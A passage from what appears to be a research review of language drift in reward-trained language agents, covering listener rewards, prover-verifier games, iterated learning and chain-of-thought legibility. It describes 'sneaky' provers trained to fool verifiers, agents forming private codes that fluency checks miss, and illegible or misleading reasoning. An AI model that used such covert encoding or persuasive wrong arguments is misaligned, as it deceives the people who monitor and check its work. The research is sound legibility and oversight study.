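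When they simply prompted GPT-5.6-Luna to act as a user, its messages expressed 85.8% of the sub-goals, but only 4.9% of its conversations passed as human, though a person could probably follow its messages easily. If an agent's messages only need to be clear, a reward for human-likeness would penalise them for being polished and complete, and a trait score like HAL's would favour typos and omitted explanations.

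The opposite case is the caption "Mike has a hat" from Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment. A person wrote it, but it fitted both pictures. A discriminator given only the caption and the target has no basis for scoring it low. One that was also given the distractor might score it low if its human examples came from people trying to tell the two pictures apart, because they would rarely choose that caption.

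Gul and colleagues' run without the coverage and termination rewards suggests that a discriminator can learn this kind of information. The simulator still expressed 89.8% of the sub-goals, nearly two points more than UserLM-2.0. Gul and colleagues attribute this to their discriminator, which reads the task description and, they think, has learned that real conversations carry out the task. The equivalent for a referential game would be a discriminator trained on messages that people wrote for a particular listener and a particular pair of images. It would need many more human examples than a caption collection provides and, unlike a listener reward, it still wouldn't test what a reader understands from the message.

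## What does a listener model add, and what does it miss?

A listener model tests whether a message gets its content across, which neither a likelihood reward nor a judge of human-likeness does. Its results match those of human listeners fairly well if it learned from human language and stays fixed while the speaker trains. They match poorly if it learns alongside the speaker, because the two can develop meanings that nobody else knows. A listener reward does little to keep the wording natural. Speakers rewarded for being understood have dropped small grammatical words and moved away from human phrasing, in one experiment even when the listeners were people.

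### Co-trained and fixed listeners

*Comprehension-guided referring expressions* (2017) describes an early version of the listener reward, for phrases that pick out one region of a photograph. A comprehension model learns to find the region a phrase refers to and is then used in place of human comprehension. During training, it can guide the speaker by raising the probability of words that help it find the region and lowering the probability of words that don't. It can also guide the trained speaker as it writes. The same model can therefore supply a reward or a score for reranking. Andreas and Klein used their listener for reranking.

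Lazaridou and colleagues used both co-trained listeners and a fixed listener, which they trained on human captions and then froze. For each pair of images, they trained the fixed listener on the target caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, so its training captions tended to distinguish the two images.

A speaker and a co-trained listener can develop a private convention from a small chance imbalance. Suppose the target happens to be the darker picture in 60% of the games in which the speaker sends "Mike has a hat". The listener then does best by picking the darker picture whenever it reads that sentence. Once it does, the speaker gets a reward of 1 for sending the sentence when the target is darker and −1 when it is lighter, so it stops using the sentence for lighter targets. Soon the listener is right every time, although a person still couldn't infer anything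 about brightness from the sentence. A fixed listener can't learn from the initial imbalance, so this process never starts.

### Private meanings in human sentences

The "Mike has a hat" message comes from an experiment in which a product-of-experts reranker chose among human captions. Lazaridou and colleagues let training change more and more of the two agents. Training updated the listener's other weights throughout.

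| Components that training changed | Co-trained listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

The image networks probably matter because they had already learned to recognise objects. Freezing them limits the agents to features useful for that task, whereas letting them change allows the agents to use anything that distinguishes two pictures, including overall brightness.

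The evidence is stronger for the gap than for the fall in human success. If each human figure is based on 400 judgements, as in the main experiment, the fall from 92% to 88% is about 1.9 standard errors and could be chance. The eight-point gap in the last row is more than four standard errors.

A count of bits shows how much room there is for such conventions. A choice among 20 different sentences has 20 possible outcomes, so it can carry at most

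$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits},$$

including whatever the sentences convey by their ordinary meaning. A game with two images needs only one bit. Even five captions allow 2.3.

The listener sees only the chosen sentence, not the other 19, so the agents need a rule that gives every sentence a value to use this capacity. The rule could be arbitrary, such as whether the number of letters is odd or even. The speaker then sends a candidate with the value it needs. If the rule spreads its values evenly, at least one of the 20 candidates has the needed value 99.7% of the time when there are four possible values (two bits), 93% of the time when there are eight (three bits), and 72% of the time when there are sixteen (four bits).

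Rewarding fluency doesn't prevent this. Suppose half of the base model's output has the value 0 and half has the value 1, and the speaker needs each value in half of its games. In the games where a sentence $m$ has the right value, the speaker sends it twice as often as the base model would, and in the other games it never sends it. Its overall probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\pi_0(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \pi_0(m),$$

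exactly the same as before. A language model or discriminator that reads the messages without knowing what the speaker had to convey can't find anything wrong with them.

This calculation gives a limit on what agents could do. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents had no reason to invent such a complete code, because they needed to convey only one bit and the captions' ordinary meaning usually supplied it. But the calculation shows that neither reranking nor a fluency reward can guarantee that a message means the same thing to a person as to the trained listener.

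### What happens when the fixed listener gives the reward

Lazaridou and colleagues then retrained four of their speakers with rewards from the fixed listener. The table compares these speakers with the earlier versions, which had trained with their own listeners. The fixed listener and people judged both versions.

| Speaker | Fixed listener, before | Fixed listener, after | People, before | People, after |
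|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 77% | 81% | 69% | 75% |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 0.1 | 71% | 80% | 71% | 68% |
| Product of experts, no prior | 81% | 93% | 81% | 86% |
| Noisy channel | 84% | 88% | 86% | 87% |

Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the fixed listener helped the weaker speakers. That holds for the fine-tuned speaker and the product of experts, though each gain is only about 1.9 standard errors. The multi-task speaker did slightly worse with people, even though its success with the fixed listener rose by nine points.

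On average, the new reward raised success with the fixed listener by about seven points and success with people by about two, so some of what the speakers learned was specific to this listener. The noisy channel gained little because it was already close to the 87% that people reached with the most distinctive human captions.

Before any speaker had trained against it, the fixed listener was a much more reliable measure of whether people would succeed than the co-trained listeners were. Across the nine speakers in the main experiment that wrote or selected English captions from a captioning network, the fixed listener's success rates have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with people's, compared with about 0.1 for the co-trained listeners. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that the fixed listener's scores for individual messages predicted whether people would succeed (p < 0.005).

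The fixed listener also picks the wrong target for some messages that people understand. With randomly chosen human captions, it found the target 72% of the time, compared with 81% for people. With the human captions that the product of experts selected, it scored 85% and people scored 93%. Using it as a reward would therefore penalise some clear English.

Broader training isn't enough to make a listener safe either. When Fried and colleagues tuned one older method to maximise a listener model's success, some of the captions confused people. A listener may agree with people on ordinary messages but disagree on the messages that a search for high scores finds. While a speaker is being trained, occasional checks with people are the only direct way to notice this disagreement.

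### Prover-verifier games

A listener can also check an argument instead of identifying a picture. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used such a listener to make a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems easier for people to check. The speaker, called the prover, writes a step-by-step solution that ends in an answer. The listener, called the verifier, is a much smaller model that estimates whether the solution is correct. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

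When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the prover solved more problems but its solutions became harder to read. They grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and later became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The task reward thus caused language drift in a large modern model, despite a small KL penalty during training.

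The prover-verifier game adds an opponent. In each round, training goes through three steps.

1. Train the verifier from its original weights to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions by the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Give the prover one of two roles at random and train it with a policy-gradient method. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role it should write a convincing solution with a wrong answer.
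3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

$$r = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

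A helpful prover gains 0.8 points for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, while a sneaky prover loses 0.8 points for it. Either prover loses one point for any solution that scores at or below average, whether or not the answer is correct.

The verifier learns from the prover's messages, as a co-trained listener does, so the two might develop a private code, but the sneaky role makes this less likely. If the helpful prover marked its correct solutions with an unusual phrase, the sneaky prover could copy it, and the next verifier would learn to ignore the phrase. Kirchner and colleagues saw signs of this process. After the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance.

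A second reward applied the same fixed penalty to every solution that gave the wrong kind of answer for its role. With this reward, the two roles kept easily recognisable styles and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles rather than judge the mathematics.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went well when the verifier's pretraining had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with empty phrases. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust. Both failures fit the idea that a listener has to be capable enough to follow the argument but not so capable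 that it can follow arguments that people can't, though poorly chosen training settings might explain them instead.

In the main human study, 75 people judged solutions under the 45-second limit, without feedback on whether their judgements were right. Kirchner and colleagues left out four people who did no better than guessing, which left 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the prover solved considerably more problems than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to judge.

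Training against a small model therefore made the text easier for people to check, at least for short problems with standard solutions. The sample balanced correct and incorrect solutions, so people couldn't do well by accepting everything. But the incorrect ones were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence that people also find sneaky solutions from late in training harder to judge comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have distorted the results.

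### The legibility tax and a separate translator

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Part of the loss may arise because the same text is both the model's working and its explanation, and a style that is easy to check may not be the best one for finding the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn the working into a readable justification.

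Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, to give correct answers and then kept it fixed. A translator based on the same model reads the solver's solution and rewrites it for a smaller verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

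| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This follows from the design, since copying an answer can't change whether it is right. The ordinary game did much worse here than in the earlier work. Kim and Lee say one reason may be that their prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof.

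Kim and Lee did no human evaluation, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier for people to check. They report that the text generally became shorter and more structured over two rounds. Their measure of faithfulness compares only the final answers, so a translation could be rated faithful even if it presents an argument that the solver never used.

The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the faithful translator then has to argue for a wrong answer. The reward does little to make that argument look weak. In these cases, a translation that the verifier scores below average always loses 2 points, while one that it scores above average loses less. This does no harm in Kim and Lee's theory, because the ideal verifier rejects every wrong answer, but a person in a hurry might accept some.

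### When being understood doesn't require grammar

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tested whether communicative success could help a language model learn grammar, as it may help children. Their speaker, a model with 60 million parameters, reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener, a frozen question-answering model, receives only the summary and a question about the passage. The reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one.

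A speaker could earn a high reward by copying the whole passage, so Stöpler and colleagues added a cost for length. With $s$ for the summary and $c$ for the original passage, the score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{overlap} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\text{length of } s}{\text{length of } c}.$$

They worried that this would encourage telegraphic speech, which leaves out words like "the" and "of". In an invented example, dropping such words shortens a summary from 50% to 30% of the passage's length and lowers the overlap from 0.60 to 0.55. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the full version scores higher, 0.49 against 0.47. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the telegraphic version scores higher, 0.13 against 0.05.

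In tests run before the speaker was trained, scrambling a passage's words or deleting parts of it made the listener's answers steadily worse. Removing all the common function words made the answers only slightly worse. The listener reward therefore puts some pressure on the speaker to be grammatical, but very little to keep function words.

Without a length cost, the trained speakers' reward rose and their summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%. With a length cost, the summaries became denser and more telegraphic as $\lambda$ increased. Stöpler and colleagues also replaced the length cost with a cost on surprisal, the negative log probability of the text under the listener. This cost is another form of likelihood reward, and it largely prevented telegraphic speech because leaving out expected words makes the remaining ones less probable.

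No version improved the speaker's grammar on either of two tests. When Stöpler and colleagues started with a speaker trained on only 70 million tokens of text, the reward didn't rise in any of four runs and the output soon became nonsense. The experiments were small, with 240 training steps in the main runs, so they don't rule out a benefit at a larger scale. But they show that a frozen listener can do little to preserve grammar. A person could probably also follow many of the telegraphic summaries, so this failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model and people disagree.

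### People as the listeners

Using people as listeners removes the doubt about whether a listener model understands messages as people do. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) compared what people did after reading a model's instruction with the actions the instruction was meant to describe, and trained the model on the result. *COGEN* (Gul and Artzi, 2024) applied a similar method to a referential game with ten abstract shapes made of puzzle pieces. Its 8-billion-parameter model played with people, as the speaker in half the games and as the listener in the other half.

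The model first learned from 104 successful games between people. Gul and Artzi then ran four rounds of games and retrained the model between rounds using REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Each system played 2,000 games in each role in the first round and 500 more in each later round. Payments for the games totaled $12,980 across the full experiment.

The baseline learned each role only from its own games in that role. The full system linked the roles in two ways. The first is reranking, in which the model, as speaker, draws several descriptions and uses its own listener probabilities to choose among them. Gul and Artzi gave the speaker's probabilities no weight in this choice because those probabilities favoured very short descriptions. The second is data sharing. Whenever the model correctly interprets a person's description, that description becomes a training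 example for the model as a speaker, and the model's own successful descriptions become training examples for it as a listener.

| System | People's success, first round | People's success, fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.5% | 61.0% |
| Full system | 52.0% | 78.1% |

People getting better with practice can't explain the improvement. Gul and Artzi also deployed the first version of the full system in the last round, and people did only 2.6 points better with it than in the first round.

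This check also allows a rough comparison between reranking and fine-tuning. In the last round, people succeeded about 55% of the time with the first version, which reranked its descriptions but had not learned from any rewards. They succeeded 61% of the time with the baseline, which had learned from three rounds of rewards but didn't rerank. The comparison puts reranking at a disadvantage because the first version's listener had learned from just 104 games. The full system did far better than either, which suggests the two methods work well together, though data sharing also contributed.

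The baseline's messages moved away from human language even as people understood them increasingly well. Gul and Artzi measured this drift with MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of model texts resembles a collection of human texts. The full system's messages moved closer to human language over the same rounds. A speaker that learns only from the success of its own messages gets no examples of human phrasing, so even a perfect listener would not steer it towards human phrasing.

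Data sharing did the most to prevent this drift, because it kept adding new human descriptions to the speaker's training. Reranking did more to keep descriptions specific to the situation, so the model described the same shape differently depending on the other nine shapes. Every system's vocabulary still shrank from round to round, and even the full system used far fewer different words than people did.

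## Can fine-tuning stay close to natural language, and what does that cost?

Fine-tuning can stay close to natural language with little or no loss of task success, at least in small experiments. In the translation game of Lee and colleagues, seeded iterated learning produced better German than unconstrained training, and its English messages overlapped with human captions as much as they had before training. Evidence of a loss comes mainly from models that reason in text before they answer. A theorem published in October 2026 implies that limiting drift always limits reward, but its definition of drift includes growing certainty about the answer.

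### Seeded iterated learning

Cognitive scientists use iterated learning to study how a language changes when each generation learns it from the one before. A learner who hears only a limited sample tends to keep the regular patterns, which it can work out from a few examples, and to lose the irregular ones. Lu and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that already have a language and should keep it. The agents start as "students", and training repeats these steps:

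1. Copy the student speaker and listener to make a teacher speaker and listener.
2. Train the two teachers together on the task, for 4,000 updates in the translation game.
3. Have the teacher speaker write a message for each training input, taking the most probable word at every step.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages by supervised learning, for only 200 updates.
5. Keep the student speaker fixed and train the student listener on its messages, for 300 updates.

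The student speaker learns about the task only by imitating a teacher trained on the task reward, and its training stops before it can memorise the teacher's quirks. In most rounds, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's messages than to the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English got worse immediately.

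The lengths of the phases matter. In a simpler game with invented words, imitation kept interrupting task learning when the teacher phase was short, while a long teacher phase produced a teacher that had already drifted. Long imitation lowered the language score when the student copied the teacher's full probability distribution, but did no harm when it copied only the teacher's top messages.

Lu and colleagues' speaker sent real words to the listener, but instead of using REINFORCE, they computed the gradient as if it had sent a blend of words weighted by probability. This gives each word its own learning signal, but it requires access to the listener's weights, so it can't train a speaker directly with a person as the listener. They say the method would also work with reinforcement learning.

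The table gives averages over five runs, each measured when its German score was highest. "Self-play with human data" adds supervised training on the original human translations to every task update, much like the multi-task speakers of Lazaridou and colleagues. The last column shows how often an image-matching model used the English message to pick the right picture out of 20.

| Training | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (messages) | Negative log-likelihood of messages | Right picture |
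|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task only, message length limited | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Self-play with human data, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Self-play with human data, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Self-play with human data, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
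| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning had the highest German score and kept the English score at its starting level. It beat self-play with a weight of 1 by only 0.9 points on the German score, though that is several times the variation between runs. Self-play at that weight is a simpler method and was slightly better at matching messages to pictures.

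Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards a language model trained on image captions. It did worse than task-only training on both the German and the English. They blame the penalty's entropy term, which encourages the speaker to try more varied messages. A likelihood reward without that term did better, but the English still drifted further than with seeded iterated learning. Unlike the pretrained speaker, the caption model doesn't read the French sentence, so this wasn't a test of the usual KL penalty.

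Twenty-two people compared pairs of English sentences. When they could see the French sentence, they preferred the sentences from seeded iterated learning to those from task-only training 88% of the time and to those from the pretrained speaker 60% of the time. Without the French, they preferred them to the pretrained speaker's only 41% of the time. Neither comparison with the pretrained speaker is statistically significant. People preferred the human captions to the sentences from seeded iterated learning 77% of the time with the French and 98% without it.

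The method thus preserved rather poor English. The pretrained speaker described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man named after a rock man". After seeded iterated learning, the message was "a man that the datawall of the datad". Rare words still caused problems, and training on the task didn't always fix errors from pretraining.

### A late collapse and a combined method

Later the same year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found a weakness in each of the two best methods. With self-play on human data, the English score held up for about 150,000 steps, then suddenly collapsed. A table that reports each run at its best German score can hide such a collapse. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but it gave human translations a much lower probability than self-play did.

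That second weakness is drift in the direction Sullivan and Koller measure, from human language to the model. Best-of-$n$ selection also causes this drift.

The combined method's only change is that the teacher also trains on the original human translations while it learns the task. The student then imitates the teacher's messages as before. In five runs, the combined method avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score and a German score about as good as the other methods'. Human translations were more probable under the combined method than under seeded iterated learning alone, but less probable than under self-play.

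A conflict between the two goals may have caused the collapse. Lu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes computed from the task and those computed from the human data, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Under self-play, it stayed near zero at first and turned negative just as the English collapsed. Under the combined method, it showed no such trend. The conflict may have arisen because the human translations came from talks while the game used image captions. Giving the human data more weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and it lowered the German score.

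The added training time is modest. On the same type of graphics processor, 200,000 steps took 17 hours for task-only training, 18 for seeded iterated learning and 24 for the two methods that reuse human data. Unlike reranking, these methods add no computation per message once training ends.

### Elastic Reset

Returning to the pretrained model from time to time sounds like an obvious defence. Lu and colleagues tried restarting their students from it, but the task score soon stopped improving. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) gets around this by keeping a second set of weights, a moving average of the model's recent past. With $\theta$ for the current weights, each training step updates the average by

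$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where $\eta$ is slightly below 1. At regular intervals, the method replaces $\theta$ with $\bar\theta$ and then sets $\bar\theta$ back to the weights of the base model.

The average starts each interval at the base model and moves towards the newly trained weights, so a reset takes the model only part of the way back. With $\eta = 0.99$, the base model's share of the average is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The interval between resets and $\eta$ therefore determine how strongly each reset pulls the model back. The method adds no penalty to the reward and needs no human text or listener model during training.

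*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* reports more reward and less drift in the same number of training steps. It claims the best results to date on a small benchmark for translation through an intermediate language, and better results than every baseline on a film-review sentiment task. A chatbot for technical questions, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, also improved. The model presumably recovers well after a reset because the average still contains much of what the model learned in training, which a full return to the base model would erase.

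### Imitating the best of one's own samples

Fine-tuning can also copy what a reranker does. The trainer draws $n$ outputs from the base model for each training input, picks the best, and teaches the model to produce such outputs in a single attempt. With 10,000 training inputs and $n = 20$, this takes 200,000 samples. Each later message needs one sample instead of 20, so after about 10,500 messages fine-tuning has used fewer samples in total than reranking, not counting the computation for the weight updates.

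The simplest version is supervised training on the winners, which Andreas and Klein tried in 2016 with disappointing results. A more exact version uses the formula for best-of-$n$ given earlier. If $u(m)$ is the percentile of message $m$ among the base model's outputs, then without ties best-of-$n$ sends $m$ with probability $\pi_n(m) = n\,u(m)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(m)$. For a model $\pi$ in training, this gives

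$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln u(m)] - \ln n.$$

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the reward $\ln u(m)$ with a KL penalty of weight $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.053 for best-of-20. The trainer can estimate $u(m)$ by scoring a batch of the base model's outputs and calculating the fraction that score lower than $m$.

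Replacing the raw score with the percentile limits the damage from a scorer that greatly overrates one string. $\ln u$ can't exceed zero however high the raw score is, and at the optimum no message is more than $n$ times as probable as under the base model. A trained network only approximates the optimum, so it may exceed that factor of $n$.

*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods in this family. Amini and colleagues (2024) estimate the distribution of rewards and use it to update the model. Sessa and colleagues (2024) minimise the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which discourages the model from writing messages the reranker wouldn't select and from dropping messages it would. Other methods learn from the best and the worst sample in each batch.

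In their own experiments, the model is still used with a reranker after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the share that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%. But with 128 attempts and a perfect checker, the share fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The fine-tuned model was more confident and its attempts varied less, so there were fewer different solutions to select from.

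Bagirov and colleagues therefore reward each group of $k$ samples according to its best member. Suppose three samples score 0, 0.5 and 1, and the groups are pairs. The worst and middle samples each belong to one pair whose best score is 0.5 and one whose best score is 1, so they get the same reward. The top sample gets more because both its pairs have a best score of 1. This makes training less likely to abandon a strategy just because it usually comes second. The method raised the best score within a group by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods. The outputs were programs that tests could check, so the result provides little evidence about language drift, but it suggests how fine-tuning and reranking could work together.

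### DeepSeek's language reward and a disputed finding

Current reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model a reward when a program confirms that its final answer is right. The chain of thought itself is not scored, so the reward does not directly encourage the model to keep it readable.

DeepSeek saw the effect in its R1-Zero model, whose reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, it added a language-consistency reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller cite this as evidence that limiting drift lowers reward. Performance may have dropped because switching languages had helped the model reason, or only because the added term weakened the signal from the task. Sullivan and Koller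 also doubt whether switching languages is drift at all, because bilingual people do it too.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported a more serious problem. He had GPT-4o rate R1's reasoning on 100 difficult science questions, with three samples per question and higher scores for text that was harder to read. The average score was 4.30, and 29.4% of the samples scored 7 or more.

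These numbers depended on which company ran the model. In the blog post *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the test with Jose's code but a different provider.

| Provider running R1 | Average illegibility | Samples scoring 7 or more | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% |
| Novita (new run) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% |

The 20.3% was recalculated from Jose's published data and doesn't match the 29.4% in his paper. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the new run. The runs probably differed because the first provider used a damaged or badly configured copy of the model. Jose replied that the new results were "pretty convincing" and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

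He still finds it interesting that R1 seemed to make some use of the illegible passages. Sullivan and Koller cite his finding that accuracy falls considerably when those passages are removed. An illegible passage can be better than no reasoning and still worse than a clear passage, so this finding doesn't show that legibility reduces accuracy.

There are better examples of unreadable reasoning from other models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Such examples show that unreadable reasoning occurs, but not whether the model would have done the task equally well with readable reasoning.

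### Three small models learn arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller tested whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to follow than supervised training does. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems also used in the best-of-$n$ experiments. They trained one version of each model to reproduce the written solutions and another with a reward for correct final answers. They trained each version five times, for 30 runs in all.

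To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from its beginning to 90% of its length. Three other small language models then read the partial text without seeing the problem and guessed the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The legibility columns below give the area between the two curves, which is not in percentage points. The area is negative when the text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

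| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to what Qwen could already do before training. The base model often solved a problem correctly and then invented and answered new ones, which spoiled its final answer. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and Sullivan and Koller argue that this kind of learning produces new ways of writing as a side effect.

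They also tested how well separate runs of each model could interpret one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-learning runs did worse than the supervised runs, apparently because each had drifted in its own direction. For Qwen, the supervised runs did worse. A model may therefore not reliably interpret another model's reasoning, even if both were trained on the same task.

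The drift was mild. In one problem, John adopts a dog and pays for grooming that costs \$100, less a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is \$100" in its reasoning and still reached the right answer, \$70. Calling the grooming price the cost of the dog is semantic drift, but a person could probably follow the reasoning.

The experiment compares text from models trained on human solutions with text from models that weren't, so some of the difference may come from the benefit of human examples rather than harm from reinforcement learning. Comparing the trained models with their own base models would separate the two effects. The explanation for Qwen is based on one model, which differed from the others in more than its skill at arithmetic. No people took part, so the results may partly reflect which style of solution is easiest for small language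 models to continue.

### Must limiting drift limit reward?

Alongside the experiments, Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems. They define drift over the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ together. With $P_H$ for the distribution of human language and $x$ for a problem,

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_H(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

- **Reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift.** The proof mixes the starting model with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning followed by the best answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls, but the drift increases without limit.
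- **Supervised training permits only finite drift.** A model whose fit to a fixed set of examples never gets worse can't move infinitely far from human language.
- **Every limit on drift lowers the highest possible reward.** For any limit, some larger one allows a higher expected reward.

The finite limit in the second theorem can be very large. If some reasoning is a million times rarer in the training examples than in human writing, the limit from the proof is at least about a million nats. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a supervised run may drift further than a reinforcement-learning run on the same task.

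The third theorem holds because the policy with the highest reward always gives the most likely correct answer, so it assigns every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give those other answers, and the KL divergence is infinite when $\pi$ rules out anything that $P_H$ allows. So no model with a finite limit on the divergence can reach the maximum reward, and loosening the limit slightly always lets the model give the most likely correct answer a little more often.

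The definition splits into one term for the reasoning and one for the answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_H(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_H}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_H(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z)\big)\big].$$

Suppose people answer a problem correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write down, and a model writes the same reasoning as people but answers correctly more often. The first term is then zero.

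| Correct answers | Drift in the reasoning | Total drift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.14 nats |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.37 nats |
| 99.99% | 0 | 0.60 nats |
| 100% | 0 | infinite |

Cutting the errors by a factor of ten adds only about 0.23 nats, so a model can get very close to the maximum reward with little drift even on this definition. If the limit applies to the reasoning alone, the theorem no longer holds, because a model in the mathematical setting can reason exactly as people do and then always give the best answer.

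Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that changing the answers while the reasoning stays the same is itself language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. A model that wrote such reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words with a different meaning.

This is a fair point about a model whose reasoning argues for 7 and whose answer is 12, because it would mislead anyone monitoring it. But a model can also do better than people by writing correct reasoning in clear English, and the definition counts that as drift too if few people would reason that way. Suppose 1% of people solve a problem, and 99% of the time a model writes the kind of solution they do. If nothing else changes, its drift is about 4.5 nats, even though every sentence is one that a person might write.

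A real model may still lose accuracy if its reasoning has to stay readable, because it needs the text to work out the answer. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with text written for another problem, the probability of its original answer fell in every run. The theorem leaves out this dependence because it lets a model give any answer after any reasoning. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much accuracy a model would lose if its reasoning were limited. Sullivan and Koller ran no experiments on this theorem but plan to add some. They also say they haven't established how steeply reward rises with drift, and that some tasks may need very little drift.

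### Private reasoning and messages to a listener

A model reads its own chain of thought, and its writing and reading change together during training, much as a speaker and a co-trained listener do. Wording that works only for that model can therefore still earn the full reward. But a message to a person fails if the person can't understand it, so drift in messages usually lowers task success as soon as a person replaces the training partner.

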